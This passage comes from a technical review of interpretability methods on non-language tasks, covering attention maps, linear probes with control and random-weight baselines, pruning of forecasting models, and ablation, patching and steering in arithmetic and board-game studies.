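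Loveland and colleagues attribute the decline to rotary position embeddings, which Llama and Qwen models use to encode order. Before computing a score, the model rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to their positions. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. If the match between query and key is spread evenly over the coordinates, the fraction of the expected score that remains at distance *δ* is approximately

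$$r(\delta)\approx 1-\frac{\ln\delta+0.577}{\ln b}$$

where the base *b* sets the range of rotation speeds. With *b* = 10,000, about 44% remains at a distance of 100 tokens and 19% at 1,000. With *b* = 1,000,000, the figures are 62% and 46%. The even spread is an assumption about the model, and the researchers tested the formula with simulated queries and keys. A trained head can rely mainly on slowly rotating coordinates and lose much less.

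Reordering the nodes only partly solves the problem. Listing the nodes of the five-node graph in the order 2, 1, 0, 4, 3 puts neighbours at most two places apart, compared with three in numerical order. No order puts all neighbours next to each other, because the graph contains a cycle. If each node's description takes 100 tokens, neighbours two places apart are 200 tokens apart.

The same researchers added a bonus to the attention scores between tokens of different nodes, in the first half of the layers, to counteract the decline. The bonus is *λ* divided by the number of edges on the shortest path between the nodes, where *λ* is a strength set for each head. With *λ* = 1, the bonus multiplies the weight of a direct neighbour by 2.72 and that of a node two edges away by 1.65, relative to tokens without a bonus. On neighbourhoods from the citation graph Cora, accuracy in the label-counting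 task rose from 83.3% to 90.4% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3% to 87.9% in Ministral-3B.

Gains on real node classification were smaller, at most 5.0 points, and Ministral lost 1.8 points on one graph. The method supplies the correct graph distances from outside, so its success shows that more attention to nearby nodes can help, but not whether rotary embeddings caused the original errors. The bonus also draws attention away from the sink and the instructions, and a run with shuffled graph distances would show how much of the gain comes from that.

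### Near-constant entropy in forecasting models

Time-series forecasting models usually cut the input into *patches*, each a run of consecutive time steps that enters the model as one token. A bright column in their attention maps might mark a patch that matters for the forecast, such as one containing a sudden peak. But in a model built on BERT, a bright column at a separator token would more likely be an attention sink, as it is when BERT processes ordinary text.

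Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied twelve time-series forecasting models in *The Few Govern the Many*. Six were built on a mostly frozen GPT-2 or Qwen3, and six were trained only on time series. The attention maps they show, averaged over heads, are brightest on the diagonal, and they infer from this that only a few tokens matter for the forecast. They also found attention entropy between 3.7 and 3.8 in every layer of all twelve models.

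If the entropy is in nats, these two observations are hard to reconcile. An entropy of 3.75 corresponds to even attention over *e*<sup>3.75</sup>, or about 42 tokens, which is more than a few. The models read 336 time steps. If patches of 16 steps start every 8 steps, with some padding at the end, the whole input is 42 tokens. The maximum entropy is then ln 42, or 3.74, so attention would be almost perfectly even.

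That calculation assumes that every token can attend to every other. In a model that attends only backwards, the first token has an entropy of 0 and the second at most ln 2, so the maximum average over *n* tokens is

$$\bar H_{\max}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln i$$

The maximum average entropy for 42 tokens is only 2.80, and an average of 3.75 requires at least 113 tokens. A written prompt before the series would add tokens. With one token for each of the 336 steps, the maximum would be 4.83, and an average of 3.75 would mean moderately concentrated attention. Entropy should be reported with the number of tokens and the attention mask, because the same value can describe even or selective attention.

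The diagonal of an attention map can look bright even when attention is nearly uniform. For example, if a token's attention weight is 0.08 on itself and 0.022 on each of 41 others, the diagonal stands out on a heatmap scaled to its largest weight, but the entropy is 3.70, only 0.04 below the maximum for 42 tokens. A bright diagonal also doesn't show information moving between time steps, because each entry on it is a token's attention to itself.

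Since the six models without text pretraining had the same entropy, the value is no sign of something the others learned from text.

Qiu and colleagues also report that the heads within most layers have very similar attention maps, and that neighbouring layers have very similar hidden states. They regard most layers as redundant "passive spectators". Both kinds of similarity can be misleading. If two heads spread their attention over 42 tokens as in the last example, but with the peak of 0.08 on different tokens, the cosine between their weights is still 0.88. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to an incoming hidden state of length 100, the cosine between the layer's input and output is 0.995, although the added vector may contain everything the layer computed.

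### Pruning most of the layers

Qiu and colleagues removed layers from forecasting models. They scored each layer by how much its hidden states differed from those of earlier layers and how much its heads differed from one another. They kept the highest-scoring layers along with the first and last ones, then fine-tuned the smaller model. Their largest Qwen-based forecaster kept 21% of its layers, and its mean absolute error fell from 0.328 to 0.283. The largest model trained from scratch kept 23%, and its error fell from 0.308 to 0.290.

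They repeated the procedure on four published forecasters based on GPT-2, including Time-LLM. With 60% to 70% of their layers removed, these models matched or outperformed the originals in most comparisons.

Using scores based on attention and hidden states to choose which layers to keep works only slightly better than choosing at random. For three of the published forecasters, the researchers compared the two methods, keeping the same number of layers in each case. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over five datasets.

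| Forecaster | Chosen layers | All layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSCA | 0.323 | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| CALF | 0.342 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| OFA | 0.329 | 0.348 | 0.343 |

In two of the three, even random layers did better than the full model. A good forecast after pruning therefore does not confirm that the attention maps identified the important layers.

The task needs few layers, but the original model was using the ones that the researchers removed. When the researchers left out the fine-tuning step, OFA's squared error rose from 0.166 to 0.223 on one electricity dataset and from 0.429 to 0.627 on a dataset of electrical transformer temperatures. The remaining layers had depended on the missing ones and needed training to work without them. Pruning also keeps part of the language model, so it cannot show whether a forecaster needs one at all.

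### Measuring a map before interpreting it

The sink's share should come first, because it distorts other summaries. If a fraction *λ* of a token's attention goes to the sink, the entropy of its weights is

$$H=-\lambda\ln\lambda-(1-\lambda)\ln(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)H_{\text{rest}}$$

where *H*<sub>rest</sub> is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to add up to 1. With 80% on the sink and the rest spread evenly over 41 tokens, *H* is 1.24, as if the head attended to 3.5 tokens. *H*<sub>rest</sub> is 3.71, its maximum, so apart from the sink the head selects nothing. Reporting *λ* and *H*<sub>rest</sub> separately avoids the confusion.

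Liu and colleagues compute entropy from the singular values of the whole attention map. If every token attends only to itself, the entropy of each token's attention weights is 0, but the singular-value entropy is at its maximum. A "high-entropy" head in their study may therefore have very concentrated attention.

Papers that average attention over heads should also report the distribution across heads. For graphs, this means scoring each head against a target fixed in advance, such as the pairs of tokens that name neighbouring nodes, after choosing the heads on a separate set of graphs. For a time series with a known daily cycle, the target could be the patch 24 hours earlier.

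An analyst can compute a position-only baseline from the data. Every list of five edges with single-digit nodes has the same 25-token layout as the example, so the analyst can average a head's attention map over hundreds of such lists and score the average against the edges of one graph. If the average scores as well as the head's map for that graph, the head's apparent match comes from the layout. The same test works for forecasting models if the analyst averages over series of equal length whose peaks and cycles fall at different times.

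## Linear probes on hidden states

Linear probes examine the contents of hidden states, which attention maps don't show. On several non-language tasks, probes on text-pretrained models have scored far above chance. On time series, however, a probe on an untrained model scored almost as high.

### How to train a probe

The analyst first chooses a property, a layer and a token position. Because Llama attends only to earlier text, analysts often choose the prompt's last token, whose hidden state can contain information from the whole input. Some studies average the states of all tokens instead.

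The next step is to run the unchanged model on many labelled inputs and store the chosen hidden state *h* for each. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which has a weight vector *w<sub>c</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>c</sub>* for every class *c*:

$$p(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}$$

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

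$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2$$

The penalty matters because hidden states have many entries. With 4,096 entries and seven classes, the probe has 28,679 weights. If there are only 70 training examples, it can nearly always fit them perfectly, even with random labels, so only its score on new examples is informative. Analysts usually set the penalty's strength *λ* by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training data and checking on the remaining fifth, and repeating this five times with a different fifth held out each time.

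Choosing the layer by its test score also biases the reported score upward. Suppose all 40 layers of a model are equally good, but the test set is small enough that each layer's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If these variations were independent, the highest score would be 0.11 too high on average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours models with many layers. An analyst can avoid it by choosing the layer on a validation set and measuring only that layer on the test set.

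Finally, the score needs baselines. The model computes *h* from the input *X*, so *h* cannot contain more information about the label *Y* than the input does:

$$I(Y;h)\le I(Y;X)$$

A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the label from the hidden states. A classifier trained on the raw input is a natural baseline, alongside a control that probes a model with random weights.

### Control tasks and selectivity

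A probe with many weights may memorise its answers. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks, which pair the same inputs with arbitrary labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps for tagging parts of speech. The analyst gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabels each occurrence of the word with that tag. Every "walk" might become an adverb, for example. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

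$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, the analyst cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

Other papers dispute the use of control tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points less than on the real task, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that a control score reflects the probe alone, since the score should then be the same for any hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task tests only memorisation, because it gives a word like "love" a single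 tag, while in the real task the word can be a noun or a verb.

Selectivity can mislead on non-language tasks. Suppose the hidden states encode an agent's position on a 5 × 5 grid, and the control task gives each of the 25 cells a random label. If every cell has its own direction in the hidden state, a linear probe can learn any labelling, so selectivity is near zero even though the states encode the position. If the states contain only the two coordinates, a linear probe can pick out the left half of the grid but not a random scatter of cells, so selectivity is high.

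Control tasks also need items that recur, as words do. Two sensor recordings are rarely identical, so a probe cannot apply random labels learned from training recordings to test recordings, and the control score is at chance.

A control can instead target one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run would let the model recover the answer. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than their controls,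 by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Belinkov's objection that a model may not use the information a probe decodes still applies when the probe has high selectivity. Suppose two entries of a hidden state always agree in the data, but later layers use only the first. A probe that relies on the second will always be right, yet changing that entry would not change the model's output.

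### Time-series classes in hidden states

Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, compared models' written answers about time series with what probes could decode from the same prompts. Their main models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) and Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion), accept both text and images.

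Each model received a series as digits, a plot, or both, together with a multiple-choice question and hints about useful features. In the digit format, the values 1.0, 20 and 0.33 become `1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3`, so every digit is a separate token. The probes were logistic regressions, one per layer, trained on the hidden state of the final token.

They measured performance with macro F1. If *P* is the share of a class's predictions that are correct and *R* is the share of its examples that the classifier finds, the class's F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For example, a *P* of 0.8 and an *R* of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.62. Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

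The table gives the averages over six datasets when the models received both digits and a plot. The last column comes from a Llama model with random weights.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.150 | 0.261 | 0.242 | – |
| Probed | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.583 |

Uniform random guessing scores 0.296, more than any prompted model. The low scores suggest that the models often gave the same answer to every question. In a two-class task, always naming a class that makes up a share *p* of the examples gives a macro F1 of *p*/(1 + *p*). On recordings of whale calls, always naming the more common class scores 0.434, so that class makes up about 77% of the test set. Always naming the rarer class would then score 0.19, and Llama and Mistral both scored 0.190.

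A model that always chooses one option may still have hidden states that separate the classes. The probe learns the boundary between classes from labelled examples, which the prompted model doesn't have. When Schumacher and colleagues added two examples per class to the prompt, average scores fell slightly for all three models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 0.174 to 0.220 but did not help the other two.

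Rewording the prompt did not close the gap either. Across ten paraphrases, the best and worst differed by 0.088 on average. Counting a question as correct if any of 20 attempts was right raised accuracy by only 0.048.

The probes were competitive with specialised methods on some datasets but not overall. Three networks designed for time series averaged between 0.758 and 0.791, well above Qwen's 0.672. Two probes scored 1.00 on muscle signals, but that test set has only 47 recordings, and the random-weight probe scored 0.933.

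### How much an untrained model explains

Most of the improvement from prompting to probing does not require pretraining. Llama scored 0.461 higher with probing than with prompting, and the probe on random weights exceeded prompted Llama by 0.433, or 94% of that gain. The equivalent figures are 83% for Mistral and 79% for Qwen, although the random model does not share their architectures.

An untrained model can do this well because it still passes on simple statistics of its input. With small random weights, attention is nearly even, so the final token receives roughly the average of all the digits' vectors. Each of the ten digits has a different random vector, and in thousands of dimensions a linear probe can tell from the average how often each digit occurs. Digit counts contain a good deal of information about the size and spread of the readings, which may be enough to tell a desktop's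 power use from a laptop's.

The random model is a poor control for the plots. When it received only a plot, its probe scored exactly the same on all six datasets as always guessing the most common class, so the plot apparently had no effect on the hidden state. This is probably because Llama 3.2 passes images to its text layers through gates that start at zero and open only during training. If so, the random model's 0.583 is in effect a score for digits alone, while the trained models also had the plot, and their lead may come from image pretraining.

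Digit-only input gives a cleaner comparison. Schumacher and colleagues also tested two text-only models in this format, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-oss. The random-weight probe scored 0.572.

| Model | Probe, digits only | Difference from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.547 | −0.025 |
| Mistral | 0.579 | +0.007 |
| Qwen | 0.633 | +0.061 |
| Gemma | 0.596 | +0.024 |
| GPT-oss | 0.466 | −0.106 |

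Two of the five pretrained models did worse than random weights, and the average difference is −0.008. Some of the printed averages are also wrong. Llama's scores on the six datasets average 0.563 and Mistral's 0.568, which are 0.010 and 0.005 below the random model's average. With these corrections, only Qwen and Gemma did better than the random model.

The averages hide large differences between datasets, however.

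| Dataset | Classes | Training / test series | Random weights | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use of computers | 2 | 250 / 250 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.682 | 0.672 |
| Muscle signals | 3 | 267 / 47 | 0.861 | 0.866 | 0.712 | 0.933 |
| Human activities, 6 channels | 12 | 34,779 / 7,929 | 0.366 | 0.313 | 0.386 | 0.361 |
| Human activities, 3 channels | 6 | 7,352 / 2,947 | 0.583 | 0.621 | 0.735 | 0.764 |
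| Whale calls | 2 | 25,499 / 4,501 | 0.605 | 0.626 | 0.628 | 0.647 |
| Lightning and similar events | 7 | 70 / 73 | 0.433 | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.419 |

Llama beat the random model on four of the six datasets. Its lower average comes mainly from the lightning data, where the test set of 73 examples is too small for a difference of 0.098 to mean much. On the two activity datasets, the differences are larger than chance would explain given the size of the test sets, but one favors Llama and the other favors the random model.

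The best evidence that pretraining helps comes from the three-channel activity data, where Mistral beat the control by 0.152 and Qwen by 0.181. But both models are larger than Llama and have longer hidden states, which could improve a probe's results even without pretraining. Llama, the only model with the same architecture as the control, beat it by just 0.038. Probing randomly initialised versions of Mistral and Qwen would show how much of their lead comes from pretraining.

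Two tables in the paper also give different scores for the same settings, which adds to the uncertainty. For Llama with digits and a plot, the average is 0.611 in one and 0.597 in the other, so its lead over random weights is either 0.028 or 0.014. For Mistral, the averages are 0.649 and 0.631.

The paper also does not state which layer the tables report or how the researchers chose it, although an appendix on probing methods explains that they set the penalty strength by cross-validation. If they chose the layer that scored best on the test set, all the probe scores are too high, and models with more layers benefit most.

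Plots of the scores by layer are consistent with the subtraction. The curves for Llama and the random model are intermixed when the input is digits alone, but Llama scores consistently higher from about layer 5 when a plot is added. Schumacher and colleagues stress that class information appears early, in layers 1 and 2 of Qwen and around layer 10 of Llama with digits alone. But simple statistics of the input would also appear early, and the random model reaches its usual level at layer 1.

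They anticipate several of these objections. They kept the probes linear to limit memorisation, and they do not claim that the models use the decoded information. They accept that the probes may rely on simple cues such as amplitude, trend or periodicity. They also concede that a single random model is a limited control, but argue that the gap between prompting and probing is too large and consistent to depend on that control.

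That argument holds for the main comparison, because the prompted answers miss information that a linear classifier can extract from the same model given the same prompt. It does not hold for the much smaller gap between pretrained and random models. The 0.572 comes from a single random initialisation, so its variation is unknown, and leads of 0.01 or 0.02 could disappear with another. The digit-only results are therefore weak evidence that text pretraining put the class information into the hidden states.

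### Stronger baselines from a study of a forecasting model

Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, used a more demanding design to probe Toto, a model that forecasts computer-monitoring data. Toto was trained on time series, so its probe scores are not evidence about text pretraining, but the same baselines would work for Llama or Qwen.

| Baseline | Explanation that a lead over it counts against |
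|---|---|
| Linear probe on six statistics of the latest input | The label follows from the mean, spread and similar values |
| Four nonlinear models trained on the raw input | An ordinary classifier can learn the label from the same examples |
| Toto with random weights | The architecture and input scaling are enough |
| Toto's trained blocks in shuffled order | Trained weights help in any order, for example because of their size |
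| Shuffled training labels | The score is chance |

The probe could use any of 13 layers and any of three ways of selecting tokens. The researchers chose among these 39 options on validation data and repeated the procedure on five splits, keeping each series entirely within one of the training, validation or test sets.

A random-weight control is insufficient because a trained model can beat it and still score below a model on the raw input. When the label was the number of variables in a series, in four bins, Toto scored 0.471 and its random-weight version 0.250, but the best model on the raw input scored 0.961. For sampling frequency, Toto scored 0.766, higher than the best raw-input model (0.633), the random weights (0.547) and the shuffled blocks (0.567).

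The raw input may still contain the information, even though the probe outperformed the raw-input models. Those models learned from only 500 series per split, whereas the probe benefited from Toto's pretraining. To test separately whether the forecasts depend on this information, Mavani and colleagues exchanged hidden states between series. This changed a probe's output without consistently changing the forecasts.

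The shuffled blocks would be a useful addition for text-pretrained models because they keep the size and spread of the trained weights. Lu and colleagues found that these properties explain much of a frozen GPT-2's advantage on some tasks.

### Position in a grid world

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) tested Llama 3 models on steering an agent to a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. Each prompt described the grid in one of six formats, including coordinates, drawn grids and prose. With JSON coordinates, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials, compared with 30% for its best format without coordinates.

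For each format and layer, he averaged this model's activations over all input tokens and trained a linear regression to predict which cells the agent and goal occupied. He scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean, and negative for worse ones. On test data, *R*² peaked around layer 5 for coordinates and prose and around layer 10 for drawn grids. In every case it was higher than for regressions trained on shuffled targets.

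Shuffled targets are an easy baseline to beat here. The data for each format came from 50 trials with 3 to 10 steps each, so there were at most 500 examples for 4,096 activations. The regressions had no regularization penalty, and all fitted their training data perfectly (*R*² = 1.0). A regression that perfectly fits shuffled targets makes large errors on new data, and the shuffled baseline's *R*² was strongly negative. Always predicting the mean would do better, with an *R*² of about 0, without using the hidden states.

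The prompt also contains the agent's position. When the position is given as coordinates, an average over all tokens includes the vectors for those numerals, and a probe could read the numerals from that average much as it could read digit counts from an untrained model. Martorell reports no control with random weights.

Testing a probe on a different format is a stricter check, because the numerals and layout change while the position stays the same. The probes did much worse on other formats, though the drop was smaller between two similar ones. In the last layer, they did significantly better than the shuffled baseline only when trained and tested on the same format. Most of what the probes decode is therefore specific to how the prompt describes the grid.

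He then examined single entries of the hidden state, called units, at the point where the model begins to name its move. No unit responded to the same cell in all six formats, but 448 units correlated with the agent's horizontal coordinate in all six, and 258 with its vertical coordinate. He interprets these units as parts of an abstract model of space.

The model's choice of move could produce such correlations by itself. When the agent is in the leftmost column, four of the five possible goal columns are to its right, whereas none are when it is in the rightmost column. A unit that helps the model write "RIGHT" would therefore correlate with the horizontal coordinate in every format, even if it did not represent position. Comparing only steps on which the model chose the same move would remove this effect.

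Martorell also tested whether navigation depends on such units. When he silenced 286 units that predicted, in all formats, whether the chosen move was correct, the success rate was 55%, compared with 59% for the intact model. With the position units silenced, it was 62%. These results show no sign that navigation depends on these units, but a moderate effect is possible, because with 100 trials per condition the difference between 55% and 59% has a standard error of about 7 points. Martorell also silenced every unit that predicted correct moves in the JSON format, but this removed 59.7% of all units and the model stopped giving coherent answers, so the test was uninformative.

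Performance on mazes also depends on the format. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models mazes as lists of connections or as drawn grids. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes in list form but only 34% in grid form. The models also tended to treat a repeated question as a new one. Li and colleagues conclude that language models do not develop robust spatial world models.

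The maze experiments did not examine hidden states, and the time-series results show that a model can fail on a question even when its hidden states contain the answer. The scoring may also understate success, because many of the mazes have several workable paths but an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference path.

### Chess and Othello positions

Chess is a harder test of whether a model tracks a position, because a move list does not directly show where the pieces are. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) trained 737 linear probes on the hidden states of an unmodified Qwen model given games in standard chess notation. The researchers developed their claims on Qwen and evaluated a Mistral model only afterwards. They conclude that ordinary instruction-tuned language models implicitly learn a representation of chess.

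Probes can easily reach high accuracy on some chess properties. If the white queen is equally likely to be on any of the 64 squares, a probe that always predicts that it is not on d5 is right 98.4% of the time. The move list also reveals much of the board. After "Nf3", a knight stays on f3 until it moves or is captured, so a simple rule could predict that each square holds the last piece to arrive there. A probe's accuracy suggests that the model tracks the game only if it beats both baselines.

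Othello research shows that the choice of label can also make a probe fail. In work that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, a model trained only on lists of Othello moves seemed at first to need nonlinear probes. Later, linear probes could decode the board, but only when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. To see why, let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *m* be +1 for a piece of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece. A piece is black when

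$$m\cdot t=+1$$

If the hidden state contains *m* and *t* as separate entries, a linear probe can read *m* directly but cannot compute their product. A low score may therefore mean only that the analyst chose the wrong label. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) uses relative labels, with separate probes for empty squares, own pieces and enemy pieces. The problem does not arise in every model, however, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that linear probes with absolute colours matched, and sometimes exceeded, earlier accuracies for models trained on chess games.

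Editing the decoded Othello board changed the moves the model predicted, which is stronger evidence that the model uses its board representation than any probe score. But the Othello and chess models learned from game moves, so their results don't show what text pretraining provides.

### Prediction errors and running totals

Some tasks require a quantity that changes with every step. In reinforcement learning, one such quantity is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than expected:

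$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the expected future rewards before and after the step, and *γ* discounts the future. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this kind of learning with sparse autoencoders. These networks break a hidden state down into a small number of active features without using labels.

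A feature that correlates with the temporal-difference error *δ* should also be compared with the reward alone, because a feature that encodes only the reward would correlate with *δ* too. For example, with *γ* = 0.9, *V*(*s*) = 0.8 and *V*(*s*′) = 0.5, *δ* is 0.65 when the reward is 1 and −0.35 when the reward is 0. Comparing steps with equal rewards but different value estimates would show whether the feature encodes *δ* or only the reward.

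When a model adds a row of numbers, the quantity that changes is the running total. In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied models that do this without writing down any steps. For `13+24+41=`, they expected the hidden state at the second plus sign to contain 37. They probed Qwen-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, and used only the states at plus and equals signs because the state at a number would also reflect that number.

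In the first experiment, a probe predicted which of ten equally common totals was correct, so chance accuracy was 10%. The main probe was nonlinear. The table gives its best accuracy in the first ten layers and its best accuracy in the later layers.

| Layers | 2nd plus | 3rd plus | 4th plus | 5th plus | Equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 92% | 92% | 92% | 87% | 75% |
| Later | 100% | 99% | 74% | 62% | 37% |

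When the probes had to predict every digit of a three-digit total, accuracy in the later layers fell sharply after the second plus sign. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model computes running totals but loses precision as the sum gets longer.

A linear probe may be able to read the total from the early layers even if the model does no addition. Suppose that in `3+5+4=` the equals sign attends evenly to the three numbers, so that it receives the average of their vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there is almost certainly a direction *w* along which the vector of each digit *d* has exactly the value *d*, even if the vectors are random. Along *w*, the average has the value 4, and three times that is the total, 12. Longer numbers complicate this, but a probe on an untrained model might still score well, and Chen and colleagues don't report testing one.

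They argue that the early layers really calculate, because accuracy hardly changed when the formulas included a subtraction. But their formulas subtract only the last number, and the probe was at the second operator sign. The numbers before that sign were still added, so the test could not show whether the early layers handle subtraction.

The later layers provide better evidence. When the prompt told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", probe accuracy fell substantially in those layers but not in the first ten. An average of digit vectors would not depend on the instruction, so the later states seem to reflect the task as well as the digits.

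The accuracy of a linear probe dropped to almost zero between layers 50 and 65, and the accuracy of a nonlinear probe later rose sharply. Chen and colleagues infer that the model changes to a nonlinear code. Alternatively, the nonlinear probe may do part of the calculation itself, since by their count it has 829,400 weights and the linear probe has 40,960. A control task that assigns a random digit to each pair of numbers would measure how much the nonlinear probe can memorise.

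To test whether the model uses its intermediate states, they blocked attention to the first number from every token after the first plus sign, so the number's value could reach those tokens only through the plus sign. On sums of two to ten single-digit numbers, the model still gave some correct answers, but its accuracy fell considerably. The plus sign can therefore pass on information about the first number, but it cannot contain a running total because only one number comes before it. Blocking later tokens' attention to all the numbers before the third plus sign, for instance, would test whether that plus sign can pass on a running total.

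## Interventions that test whether the model uses what maps and probes show

Chen and colleagues blocked attention to a number, SLASH redistributed attention on graph prompts, and Takagi replaced single blocks. These were all interventions, but the most detailed interventions on non-language tasks concern arithmetic in Llama models. Llama 3 represents whole numbers up to about 1,000 as single tokens, so researchers can follow a number through the layers at one position.

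### Ablation, patching and steering

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a head's output to zero. But zero may be far from the output's usual values. Suppose one entry of a head's output varies between 9 and 11 depending on the input. Later layers were trained on values near 10, so setting the entry to 0 can disrupt them even if they don't use the variation. *Mean ablation* instead sets the entry to its average of 10, which removes only the part that depends on the input.

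*Activation patching* replaces a value computed on one input with the corresponding value from another. For example, an analyst runs Llama on `3+5=` and stores its hidden states, then runs it on `3+4=` but substitutes the stored state at one layer and position. The later layers then run as usual. The expected answer depends on which layer and position the analyst chose.

| State copied from `3+5=` into `3+4=` | Expected answer | Reason |
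|---|---|---|
| At the 3, any layer | 7 | The two runs have identical states there, since Llama attends only to earlier tokens |
| At the second number, first layers | 8 | The copy in effect turns the 4 into a 5 |
| At the second number, late layers | 7 | The equals sign has already received the 4 |
| At the equals sign, first layers | 7 | Nothing about the second number has arrived yet |
| At the equals sign, last layers | 8 | The state contains the answer |

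Patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts. If both prompts start with 3, copying the hidden state at the 3 from one to the other has no effect, even though the answer depends on that number. Finding the components that carry the first number requires a pair in which it differs, such as `3+4=` and `2+4=`.

Researchers usually measure probabilities rather than waiting for the answer to flip. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, score a patch by

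$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1$$

where *r* is the original answer, *r*′ is the answer to the other prompt, and *P* and *P*\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. Suppose the patch lowers the probability of 7 from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises that of 8 from 0.02 to 0.60. The two ratios are 30 and 3, so *E* is 15.5. If the probability of 8 had started at 0.002, *E* would be about 150, although the patched model behaves the same. A few prompts with tiny starting probabilities can therefore dominate an average.

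*Steering* changes a hidden state along a direction that a probe has found. If the probe reads a value as *w·h* + *b*, the smallest change that makes it read *t* is

$$h'=h+\frac{t-(w\cdot h+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = 0 and *h* = (5, 0), the probe outputs 3. To make it output 7, the analyst adds (2.4, 3.2) to *h*, which gives (7.4, 3.2). If the model's answer changes to match the new value, later layers respond to the direction *w*. But a large push can produce a state that no real input would produce, and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

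Ablation has a different limitation, which is that other components can take over from the one removed. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, examined ten components of Llama-3-8B on 99 sums of the form `A+B+C=` that the model always got right. Three heads attend mostly to C and pass information about it to the equals sign, but testing them one at a time would have missed two of them. Removing only the main one lowered accuracy to 74.7%, removing only the second lowered it to 98.0%, and removing only the third had no effect. Removing the first two together lowered accuracy to 41.4%, and removing all three lowered it to 12.1%.

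The direction of patching also affects what a study finds. Nikankin and colleagues copy a value from a run on a different sum into a correct run, which shows whether disturbing a component does damage. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, copy a value from the correct run into a run on another sum, which shows whether the component can restore the answer. If two heads carry the same number, disturbing one may do little damage, but either might restore the answer alone.

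### Whether attention explains an output

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with interventions on networks older than today's language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly used bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions and compute a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer weights these states, and a classifier receives their weighted sum. All the tasks were language tasks, such as judging film reviews, answering questions about news articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

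One study first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in output when the word is removed. It measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's *τ*, where 0.4 means that two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order and 0 means that they agree on half. The average *τ* between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on one set of film reviews and only about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts.

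Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to "waste" and gave a positive rating a probability of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed this probability by a median of 0.006. They also constructed weights that emphasised "was", and the model still gave 0.01. The two words cannot both be the main reason for the prediction, so they concluded that a heatmap of the weights does not explain it.

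The weights may have mattered so little because an LSTM mixes information from the whole text into each hidden state. If every state alone would give the classifier a score of −4.6 (a probability of 0.01), changing the attention weights leaves the score at −4.6, because the weights always add up to 1. Consistent with this, the weights agreed much better with gradients when Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, with *τ* rising to 0.69 on the film reviews.

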